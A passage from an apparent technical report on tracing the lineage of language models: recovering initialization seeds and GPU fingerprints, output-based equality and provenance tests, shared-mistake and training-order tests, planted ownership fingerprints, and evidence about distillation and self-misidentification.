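The tests described so far infer a shared origin from how similar two models are. Sometimes an examiner can also recover some of the random starting values from a finished model. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, did this for several Chinese models to find out which chips their developers had used. He reported the results in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026. The results are also relevant to lineage, and they raise the possibility that two models could share starting values without copying.

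### From a seed to billions of starting values

A model's starting weights come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from the seed. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, uses a generator called Philox. Engineers can repeat an experiment from the same starting weights by using the same seed and settings.

A graphics processor (GPU) fills a large matrix using many threads in parallel. The seed determines a separate sequence of numbers for each thread. The threads each write their first number, then move to the next stretch of the matrix and write their second. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats a simplified example from DePue. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it writes the same numbers at positions 1, 41 and 81. Only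 the first 40 positions, about 6% of the values in the example, get the same number in both cases.

The number of threads depends on the chip. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units when it fills a large matrix. That gives these counts for two generations of Nvidia chips:

| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
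|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The same seed therefore gives different starting weights on Hopper and Blackwell chips. Chips in the same row of the table arrange the numbers identically, so the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100.

### Which values survive training

Training leaves some weights almost unchanged. The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and training on a text adjusts the rows of the tokens in that text. If a token never occurs in the training data, its row may keep its starting values. Vocabularies often contain such tokens because developers reserve spare entries for later use.

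Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. This would change the numbers in an unused row but keep their proportions, so the row would still correlate almost perfectly with its starting values.

Most other weights change a lot, but they can keep a weak correlation with their starting values, which is detectable if there are many weights. For *N* weights, a correlation of *r* lies about *r*√*N* standard deviations above zero. One up matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 59 million weights, so a correlation of 0.01 would be about 77 standard deviations above zero.

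### DePue's search

DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout to find those that best reproduced the surviving pattern in each model's published weights. With so many attempts, some wrong combinations will match fairly well by chance, and he estimated that the best of these would reach about 8 sigma. That seems cautious, since the highest of six trillion normally distributed scores should be a little over 7. The strongest result for each of the six models he linked to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. He also tested the recovered settings on weights he had left out of the search, which guards against choosing a combination that fits only the weights used to find it.

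The most convincing evidence comes from tests on real chips. DePue ran unmodified PyTorch with the recovered seed on a Blackwell B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), another 16 rows were highly correlated with the generated ones, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. DePue chose the rows, so the result doesn't mean that training left 95% of the model's weights unchanged.

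The older DeepSeek-V3 served as a control. A Hopper H100 reproduced all 57,344 of the model's preserved values, but the B300 could not. The H100 also failed to reproduce the preserved rows of V4-Flash. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 preserved rows that DePue tested.

DePue showed that a chip from another manufacturer, AMD's MI300X, can produce the same layout when only 148 or 152 of its 304 computing units are active. But AMD and Nvidia chips differ slightly in one calculation. In V4-Flash, 377 preserved values should differ between the two, and 363 of them matched Nvidia while none matched AMD. The comparison was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue thinks AMD is very unlikely for them too, because a developer would have had to take the unusual step of configuring a whole cluster with only about half of each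 chip's units active.

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. This is good evidence that it works, although it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

Outside checks have been limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that, according to DePue, unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results. A 14 November analysis that Soha cites found public data for only five sets of weights, which did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

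DePue cautions that the traces show how a developer created the starting values, but a developer can create them on one system and train on another. His estimates of roughly 500 to 3,000 GPUs per training run assume that the developer used the same kind of chip for both steps. He also notes that the traces don't show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke export controls.

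### What the hardware traces add about lineage

The seed and the layout together can show whether a developer reused a component or created it afresh. DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, but the preserved rows have a Hopper layout in V3 and a Blackwell layout in V4-Flash. Rows copied from V3 would have kept the Hopper layout, so DeepSeek must have generated them again for V4-Flash. This conclusion covers only the rows tested. V4-Flash could still be a continuation of V3, since a developer could replace an embedding table and keep the rest of a model.

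Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code seems to be such a mixture. DePue found that it was built on weights from the Hopper period but contains a small part with the layout of a B200 or B300. This layout suggests that Moonshot created the part later on different hardware, while a similarity test might show only that it doesn't match the older model. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed and layout as K3. DePue says it may be K3 with further training, which fits the evidence, but a second model started from the same seed on the same type of chip would have the same traces.

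An examiner who finds no trace learns little about a model's origin. DePue recovered no signature from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and no Nvidia signature from LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained on other chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that the method needs open weights and depends on the software as well as the hardware. The search could miss traces left by an unfamiliar initialization program.

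### SeedPrints

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of the starting values in what a model computes. Even before training, a model's random weights make some outputs slightly more likely than others, and different seeds produce different biases. The method relies on these biases, which Tong and colleagues report are weak but remain statistically detectable throughout training.

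They argue that many existing fingerprints form too late. The direction of the weight vector, for example, becomes stable only after most of training is over. If someone takes an early checkpoint and trains it much further, the finished model's fingerprint may bear little resemblance to one that formed later in the original. A bias that exists before training should be present in both models.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* describes the algorithm. The tester runs each model *g* on the same *n* inputs and averages its outputs:

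ḡ = (1/*n*) Σ *g*(*x*ᵢ).

The outputs can be the scores for every token in the vocabulary or the *d* numbers of the final internal representation. The tester then does the following:

1. List the *m* positions with the highest averages in each model.
2. Keep the positions that are on both lists, called identity dimensions.
3. Test whether the two models' outputs in these positions are related.

A tester who had an untrained copy of the model could read the preferred positions directly. When only two trained models are available, the tester uses the overlap in step 2 instead. Overlap alone is weak evidence, because two random lists of 1,000 positions out of 50,000 would share about 20, and trained models should share more because both have learned which tokens are common. The correlation in step 3 is weak even within one lineage, so the method compares whole distributions of values instead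 of relying on their mean.

The choice of output to compare affects how easily someone could disguise a copy. Reordering the *d* numbers throughout a model could make a comparison of final representations fail, as with the refusal-vector fingerprint. Comparing token scores avoids this problem, but the tester has to match the two vocabularies.

Tong and colleagues could distinguish seeds in experiments with models built like LLaMA and Qwen. It is less clear how long the traces last. *Transformers Are Born Biased* found them across 10 billion tokens of training, about 0.5% of what Llama 2 received. Experiments with public models and their fine-tunes can't easily show whether the traces last longer, because a fine-tune also inherits everything its parent learned. Unless the untrained parent is available, a match could come from what the parent learned instead of the original bias. *Do Deep Networks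 Forget Initialization?* (2026) finds that the lasting effect of the starting values depends on how a network is trained, though its controlled experiments are not on the scale of large language models.

A seed can affect a model's writing as well. Suzuki, Ri and Takase found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that they could tell which of several models had written a text even when the models differed only in their random seeds. A tester can use this to recognise a particular model, but it doesn't reveal the model's seed or show that two models started from the same one.

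### When two developers use the same seed

Two developers who each pick a seed at random from the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers will almost never pick the same one. But developers often pick seeds by habit. For instance, a script on Hugging Face's *deepseek v4* page sets the seed to 42 before initializing the weights of a tiny test model. If one developer in ten used 42 for real training runs, about one pair in a hundred would share that seed.

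Two models with the same seed get the same starting values only if their developers also use the same initialization software, fill matrices of the same shapes in the same order, use the same thread layout, and divide the model among their chips in the same way. This is more likely than it sounds, because many developers use PyTorch on Hopper chips and copy published architectures. A difference in the matrices' overall scale wouldn't matter, because cosine similarity ignores it.

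So two developers could start from the same weights without either copying the other. This is an inference from how the software works. DePue's example of a shared seed involves two models from one developer, and he doesn't report a case of two developers with identical starting values.

Using different chips would remove much of the coincidence, but might not remove all of it. If two developers use the same seed to fill a matrix with 4,096 numbers per row, one on an H100 and the other on a B300, the H100 fills 66 rows before its threads generate their second numbers, and the B300 fills 74. If this is the first matrix each program fills, the first 66 rows are identical, and row 67 of the H100's matrix reappears as row 75 of the B300's. A test that matches rows could still detect this. The two programs then use up their random sequences at different rates, so later matrices at the same depth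 may have nothing in common.

The permutation test could return a tiny p-value for two separately trained models if they had identical starting values. Each unit would start with the same weights in both models, and some of that similarity could survive training, as it did in Zhang and Goldstein's small models with the same seed.

A low p-value for two models trained separately from the same starting values would not be a false positive under Zhu and colleagues' definition, because such models are not independent. It would still be wrong to conclude that one was derived from the other. A smaller p-value makes it less plausible that the similarity arose by chance from separately drawn starting values, but it doesn't distinguish copying from a shared seed, because both can produce extremely small p-values.

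Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it is uncommon for unrelated models to share starting values. Their 21 models seem to have at least seven separate origins, which can be paired in 21 ways, and none of the unrelated models showed clear signs of a shared start. But with so few pairs, shared starting values could occur in more than 10% of such pairs without appearing in the sample.

An examiner can often distinguish the two explanations by looking at what the models learned. Suppose two models start from the same weights and each moves a distance of 10 in unrelated directions during training, so that they end up about 14 apart. A fine-tuned copy of one of them might be only 1 away from its parent, although both are about 10 from the starting weights. Ordinary fine-tunes are usually this close to their parents. Tang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.9996 between Llama 2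 7B and WizardMath, which a shared seed could explain only if training had barely changed the weights.

The distinction is harder to make when someone has trained a copied model for a long time, as with Llemma. An examiner who can recover the seed and layout could regenerate the starting values, subtract them from both models and compare what remains. A derived model should share some of its parent's learned changes. But two models that start from the same weights and train on similar text might also change in similar ways, so this comparison would need a baseline from models trained separately from the same seed.

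Unused embedding rows are poor evidence of copying, even when they match bit for bit. They contain only starting values, so they would be identical whether a developer had copied them or generated them from the same seed. Rows that training has changed are better evidence, because a common seed could produce an exact match only if training also changed those rows in exactly the same way in both models.

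## Testing models through their outputs alone

Looking for a model's starting values requires access to its weights, as do the tests on weights and hidden activations. Many companies publish no weights and only let customers send prompts and read the replies. Reordered hidden units and rotated matrices don't affect tests that use only outputs, since they leave the outputs unchanged. But outputs are a less direct sign of origin. Code Llama was built from Llama 2, yet its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of the unrelated Amber do.

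Output tests use one of two null hypotheses. An equality test assumes that two services return the same distribution of text, so a rejection shows that they differ. A provenance test assumes that a suspect model is unrelated to a given one, so a rejection is evidence of a shared origin. Both tests should reject for a fine-tuned copy, but only the equality test should reject for an unrelated model.

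### Testing whether two services return the same text

Customers often rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it on its own hardware. The company may compress the weights to save money, or run a different model, without telling anyone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, show how a customer can check. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same sampling settings, and collects an equal number of completions from each. The null hypothesis is P = Q, where P is the distribution of the trusted copy's completions and Q is the distribution of the service's.

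Nobody can list the probability of every completion. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the number of possible 50-token completions has 256 digits. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the difference from samples, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt it is

MMD(P, Q) = E *k*(*y*, *y*′) + E *k*(*w*, *w*′) − 2E *k*(*y*, *w*).

Here *y* and *y*′ are two completions from the trusted copy, *w* and *w*′ are two from the service, and E is the average over random draws. The kernel *k* measures how similar two texts are. If P and Q are identical, completions from different sources are on average as similar as completions from the same source, and the MMD is 0. If there are several prompts, the test averages the MMD over them.

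Gao and colleagues use a string kernel that counts the positions where two completions have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers with "the old car" and "the old dog". The two trusted answers match in two positions, and so do the service's two answers. The four pairs with one answer from each source match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

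To get a p-value, the customer can pool all the completions, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the MMD each time. If the null hypothesis is true, the actual split is no more likely than any other to have a high MMD. The four answers in the example can form two pairs in three ways, with MMDs of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The actual split has the highest value, so the p-value is 1/3, and the customer needs many more answers to get a low one. The reasoning is the same as for shuffled hidden units, and the false positive rate is again exact if the completions are independent draws.

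This kernel can miss some differences because it only considers how often each token occurs in each position. If one model always answers "red car" or "old bus" with equal probability, and another always answers "red bus" or "old car" with equal probability, the MMD is 0. Other kernels would detect any difference given enough data, but they need larger samples. For example, one counts only identical completions, and a small sample may not contain any.

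In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue, and an average of ten completions per prompt. At a threshold of 0.05, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at detecting weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After one pass (42 steps) through 1,000 training examples, the power was above 50%, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

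### What the test found at commercial services

Gao and colleagues applied the test in the summer of 2024 to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its text differed from that of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, at a threshold of 0.01, in at least five of ten samples. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. If all 31 had served the original models, the expected number of failures would have been below one. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

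Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the audited companies, and all its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication. Together had said publicly that it quantized models, so either it had not quantized the ones in the audit or the test failed to detect the change.

A failed audit shows only that a service's text differs from the reference. A company running a model descended from the original weights could still fail if it compressed the weights, added a watermark or a hidden instruction, or used a different temperature (the setting that controls how varied the outputs are). The difference can be large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from Meta's, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo and close to the 0.04 for Phi-3 mini and OLMo 7B. Perplexity's sampled answers were less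 varied than Meta's, possibly because it used a lower temperature. If so, changing that setting altered the outputs about as much as switching to an unrelated model would have.

A failed audit does not mean that the service is worse. On a set of coding problems, services with a larger MMD between them tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39).

### Ranks and tool choices

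Equality tests have since become harder for the service to notice. A rank-based uniformity test by Xiaoyuan Zhu (not the Zhu of the independence tests) and colleagues sends each prompt to the service only once. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 completions of the same prompt with a local reference model. The auditor then scores every completion by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, and compares the service's score with the local ones.

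If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its completion is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so the places should be spread evenly over many prompts. A service with a lower temperature would choose the reference model's most probable tokens too often, and its completions would cluster at one end. Sending each prompt once also makes an audit harder to recognise than sending it ten times. But the auditor needs the reference model's token probabilities, so the test works only if the model's weights are open or the auditor already has them.

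*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to models that act as agents and choose between tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. Its kernel is 1 if two responses come from the same prompt template and choose the same option, and 0 otherwise. The squared distance therefore depends only on how often each model chooses each option. If one model picks the search engine 70% of the time and the other 60%, and both otherwise use the calculator, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in how often the models choose each option, but it can't detect differences in anything else they write.

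### Next-token agreement with control models

Equality tests can't establish descent, but the distances they measure contain some information about it. When Gao and colleagues measured the MMD between 13 models, members of the same family were usually close together. The researchers attribute this to training data, which unrelated models can also share. A provenance test therefore has to determine how similar two models could be because of shared data alone.

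Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this with control models, which are models known not to be ancestors of the suspect. They choose *T* short prompts without an obvious continuation, send them to the suspect *g* and its possible parent *f*, and record the most likely next token from each. The agreement between the two is the proportion of prompts for which the tokens match:

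μ = (1/*T*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)].

The method calculates the suspect's agreement with each control in the same way. For control *i*, the null hypothesis is μ ≤ μᵢ, that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. A *z*-test for two proportions gives the p-value. The method reports descent only if it rejects the null hypothesis for every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%. The difference is about 3.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.16.

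Nikolić and colleagues also tighten the thresholds with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits the risk of even one false rejection among several tests. They don't need this correction, because a finding of descent already requires rejecting every hypothesis. It makes the test more cautious than the stated 5% level and reduces its power somewhat.

The 5% limit applies only to the claim about agreement. If *f* and *g* are unrelated but had more similar training data than the controls, μ really is higher, and rejecting the null hypothesis is statistically correct even though the conclusion about descent is wrong. Using more prompts makes this error more likely. If agreement were 51% with the possible parent and 50% with the closest control, the difference would not be statistically significant over 1,000 prompts, but over 100,000 it would have a p-value of about 4 in a million.

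Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Hugging Face models, more than 600 in total, with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. Its precision, the share of positive findings that were correct, was 90–95%. Its recall, the share of true relationships that it found, was 80–90%. This is useful for screening, but even at 95% precision, one accusation in twenty would be wrong. The share of wrong accusations would be higher in a search where fewer of the suspects descended from a candidate.

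### Choosing the controls

In these experiments, Nikolić and colleagues used all the pretrained models in each collection as controls, 10 in one and 57 in the other. The results suggest that a crude selection of controls can work for popular models, but the researchers recommend more care with specialised ones. Two independent medical models, for instance, may often choose the same next word because they learned the same terminology. If the controls are all general-purpose models, the baseline will be too low and the test may wrongly link the two.

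Controls that are too closely related to the possible parent cause the opposite error. Nikolić and colleagues suggest Llama 3.2 3B as one of the controls for Llama 3.2 1B, but the weight comparisons described earlier traced both to Llama 3.1 8B. A fine-tune of the 1B model might agree with the 3B model almost as often as with its real parent, and the test would then miss the relationship. An examiner should therefore check the controls' ancestry first, with a weight test if possible.

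### A set of possible ancestors

Nikolić and colleagues also have a version for cases with several possible parents. It picks the candidate with the highest agreement and requires it to beat all the others. This can fail if the suspect is a fine-tune of a fine-tune, because its parent and grandparent may agree with it almost equally often. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of possible ancestors instead. Their procedure works as follows:

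1. For every prompt, calculate the distance between the suspect and each candidate, such as 0 if their next tokens match and 1 if they don't.
2. Find the candidate that is closest to the suspect on average, compared with the other candidates and allowing for random variation.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and repeat step 2. Do this 1,000 times to learn how close the closest candidate would seem if all were really equally close.
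4. If the actual result is significant, move the closest candidate into the set and start again with the rest. Otherwise, stop.

They prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains all the true ancestors with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen threshold. In one experiment, they hid two true ancestors among 50 candidates and set α to 0.05. The set contained both ancestors in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members. They used 100,000 prompts, though the results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors.

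The guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor but not the risk of including an unrelated model, so a method that always returned every candidate would satisfy it. The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, so if the candidates were 50 unrelated models, the nearest would count as an ancestor. A grandparent doesn't count if the parent is closer, and Qiu and colleagues find that similarity falls with each generation.

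With enough prompts, step 4 should also, in theory, add unrelated models to the set. The procedure stops only when the remaining candidates seem equally close to the suspect, and unrelated models will rarely be at exactly the same distance from it.

The experiments don't show this happening on a large scale. When none of the candidates was an ancestor, the average p-value was above 0.85. This is reassuring in practice but hard to reconcile with the proof, which implies an average of 0.5 if all candidates are equally close and a lower average if they aren't. The method is therefore supported more by its results on 455 small models from Hugging Face than by its theorem. Qiu and colleagues also propose using this p-value as a "non-infringement score" for a developer accused of copying, but a high value might only mean that the similarity measure failed to detect a real relationship.

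A rerun of Nikolić and colleagues' test on one of its original collections of models gave a precision of 97% and a recall of 89%, slightly better than first reported. This is a helpful check on the original result, although it covered no new models.

### Shared mistakes

Two capable models will often give the same answer because it is correct, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a common origin, especially if other models don't make it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) bases its test on this idea. The name comes from stemmatics, in which scholars study how texts descend from one another by comparing the variants that copies inherit.

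Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The examiner puts each question to the source model with the options in four different orders, and keeps it if three conditions hold:

- The source chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the orders.
- On average, it rates that answer at least as highly as any alternative.
- An unrelated model chooses that answer in fewer than half of the orders.

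The examiner selects 40 questions from these, favouring those where the source is most confident and the unrelated model is least likely to give the same answer. The suspect then answers each question in all four orders. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source's mistake.

Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5 7B chose the same answer as its instruction-tuned version 32 times and the same answer as the separate Qwen3 1.7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, it matched them 39 and 10 times, respectively.

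Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. Its AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, was 0.967. At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. In another test, they varied the system prompts, sampling settings and other features of how a service presents a model, and these figures were 0.995 and 93.5%.

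They also retested next-token agreement, the method of Nikolić and colleagues, with prompts in different formats. Base models usually receive plain text, whereas chat services wrap each prompt in a template that marks the user's turn and may add instructions. The template changes the most likely next token. With mixed formats, the method's AUC was 0.556, little better than guessing, but with plain text for every model it was 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965. The earlier precision figures are therefore a poor guide to a test on a chat service, where an outsider often can't remove the template.

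Stemma's false positive rate is less certain than it would be with 672 independent pairs. Like the unrelated pairs in the test of TrFP, the 672 unrelated pairs here come from only seven groups of related models, and 1% of them is about seven errors. The score isn't a p-value, and an examiner can't treat the 160 answers as independent trials because the four versions of each question are closely related. Building the questions requires the source's token probabilities, and a very accurate source may make few mistakes to choose from.

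### Traces of the training order

These provenance tests all compare a suspect with other models, so their results depend on which models the examiner includes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the order of the source model's training text. A palimpsest is a manuscript page with newer text written over older text. Later training similarly overwrites part of what a model learned earlier, so the model tends to retain recent text better. If the developer shuffled the source's training text at random, a model derived from the source should on average assign higher probabilities to passages from late in that order.

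The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the order in which the source model was trained on its text. Some passages are easier to predict than others, but if the order was random, difficulty isn't systematically related to position. The examiner can therefore correlate the probabilities the suspect assigns to the passages with their positions in the training order, then compare the result with the correlations for randomly shuffled orders. The p-value is exact for the same reason as in the permutation test on weights, and the test doesn't require control models.

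Suppose five passages are numbered in the order they appeared in training, and the suspect model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from least to most probable. Spearman's correlation between the two orders is 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders, eight have a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 0.067.

In practice the correlation is likely to be much weaker, so the test needs many passages. With a correlation of 0.02, the examiner would need about 14,000 passages for a p-value of 0.01, and about 79,000 for one of 10⁻⁸. Some services report token probabilities, but with others the examiner would have to estimate them by requesting many continuations of each passage.

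This test relies on the random order of the training data, whereas the weight tests rely on random starting values. Two models trained from the same starting values on separately shuffled text could therefore be independent in this test, even though they are dependent by Zhu and colleagues' definition.

Only someone who knows the original training order, usually the developer, can run the test. The order also has to be unique to that developer's training run. If two companies download the same dataset and train on it in its default order, both models may memorize the later passages better, and the test could link them even though neither company copied the other's model.

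### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also prepare for a dispute by training a model before release to give unusual answers to secret prompts. This doesn't help with models already released without such a fingerprint, and fingerprints vary in how well they survive changes to the model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNF*, use prompts that combine a writing style with a hidden cue, such as a particular variable name in a piece of code. The fingerprint worked every time in the unaltered models, and only three of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered it. After further fine-tuning of a Mistral model, the success rate was between 34% and 98%, and in some merged models it fell to zero. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, spread an owner's signature over 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each, and add an error-correcting code that can recover the signature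 even if eight of its 24 bytes are wrong. The signature survived all their tests of fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization on three models, while each of five rival methods fell to zero in at least one case. The owner must register the secret key before releasing the model, because someone who chose the key afterwards could find a signature in almost any model's answers.

### Comparison of the output tests

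The table lists what each test requires and where it is known or likely to fail. The number of passages for the training-order test is the estimate above for a correlation of 0.02.

| Test | Access | Null hypothesis | Guarantee | Queries to the suspect | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String-kernel equality test | Text from the service and a trusted copy | Both return the same distribution of text | Exact false positive rate if completions are independent | About 250 completions | Weak at detecting 16-bit storage; can't show descent |
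| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the service; token probabilities from a reference model | Both return the same distribution of text | Ranks are uniform if the null hypothesis is true | One completion per prompt | Can't show descent |
| Next-token agreement | Next tokens from the suspect, possible parent and controls | The suspect agrees with the possible parent no more than with a control | Limits false claims about agreement, not about descent | One token per prompt | Unsuitable controls; different prompt formats |
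| Provenance set | Short outputs from the suspect and all candidates | All remaining candidates are equally close to the suspect | With enough prompts, limits the risk of missing the closest candidates | Up to 100,000 prompts | May include unrelated models; guarantee may not cover grandparents |
| Stemma | Text from the suspect; token probabilities from the source | The models are unrelated, but there is no p-value | None | 160 answers | Models that handle multiple-choice questions badly; sources with few mistakes |
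| Training-order test | Token probabilities from the suspect; the source's training order | The suspect is independent of that order | Exact false positive rate if the order was random | About 14,000 passages for a p-value of 0.01 | Separate models trained in the same order |
| Planted fingerprint | Text from the suspect; a secret planted before release | The suspect did not inherit the fingerprint | Depends on the design and on registering the secret first | 192 questions in one design | Fine-tuning, merging or pruning can erase many designs |

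## Distilled models: copied behaviour with separate weights

An output test can link two models that share no copied weights, because one may have been trained on the other's answers. A company might buy access to a rival's model, collect millions of replies and train its own model on them. If that model started from random weights of its own, a weight test should find the two models independent.

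That result is correct, because Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their weights had separate starting values, whatever the student learned from. A finding of independence is therefore evidence against copied weights, but not against distillation.

People sometimes equate distilling a model with stealing its weights. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says that by distilling American models China is "in effect, stealing the weights". But a distiller gets only samples of the model's output. Someone who stole the weights could run the original model immediately, and a weight test could link a fine-tuned version to the original.

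In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens each, that would be 16 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 2's training data. This is plenty for fine-tuning but far too little to train a large model from scratch, so the reported quantity suggests that the companies had base models of their own. A weight test on a model fine-tuned this way could identify the base model, but not the source of the fine-tuning data.

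### DistilGPT-2

The activation-matching test linked DistilGPT-2 to its teacher, GPT-2, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³. The same test also linked a layer that had been retrained from random weights, so this result does not prove that DistilGPT-2 started from GPT-2's weights.

Copied weights are still the most likely explanation, since a student that learned only from GPT-2's predictions would be unlikely to develop matching units. Developers who want a smaller model often copy some of the teacher's layers into it before distillation, which would explain the match. They could instead have trained the student to reproduce GPT-2's internal representations, which might align the coordinates without copying. An examiner could distinguish the two explanations by running a constrained matching test on the original feed-forward matrices, since only copied weights should keep the hidden units in GPT-2's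 order.

### Account records

A provider's own records are the most direct evidence of distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic said DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Anthropic said it detected the campaigns from the volume, structure and focus of the prompts, and identified specific researchers from request metadata. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* counts more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is about 1% of the total, so the accusation against it is based on much less data.

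In September 2026 three American security agencies made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the developer of GLM. It says they extracted billions of tokens from American models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs for providers, including continuous use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated activity across accounts.

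All these signs can have innocent causes. Automated software runs through the night, and a reseller may have customers in many time zones. Engineers at a rival company may send thousands of prompts just to compare a model with their own. The content of the prompts is better evidence of intent than their number, but normally only the provider, which is also the accuser, can examine it.

Even complete records can't show what a company did with the answers. Anthropic's February figures, for example, are not direct evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July.

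A provider might close this gap by marking its answers. The agencies suggest secretly altering the replies sent to confirmed distillers to make the data less useful. If a provider registered a distinctive alteration in advance, sent it only to the suspect accounts and later found it in a rival's model, this would link those accounts to the rival's training. The provider would also have to show that the altered replies had not reached the rival by another route, such as a public dataset.

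### A model that gives another model's name

Soon after Kimi K3's release, users reported that it sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 study by Berczi and Kim, tested this with an empty system prompt (the hidden instruction normally given before a conversation). On 17 July, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs and Kimi in the other six. GLM 5.2 gave its own name all ten times. When Berczi and Kim repeated the test on 20 July, K3 no longer called itself Claude, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something in the service.

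Four answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. A larger problem is that a model can learn a name from text that other people have published. The web contains many conversations with Claude, and a developer can train on them without ever prompting Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found 36 models that gave another model's name in response to at least one prompt. It also mentions informal reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 calls itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, which would imply that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek if a wrong name were proof of distillation.

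A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled from Claude, since a distiller can replace "Claude" throughout the training data. Open-weight models also commonly call themselves ChatGPT, and developers may train them not to. A model trained this way might call itself Claude more often than ChatGPT even if it had learned more from ChatGPT.

Berczi and Kim also looked for a fuller imitation of Claude by telling each model that it was Claude and measuring how its behaviour changed. The table shows how often certain features appeared in answers to scenarios that rewarded lying.

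| Model | Phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
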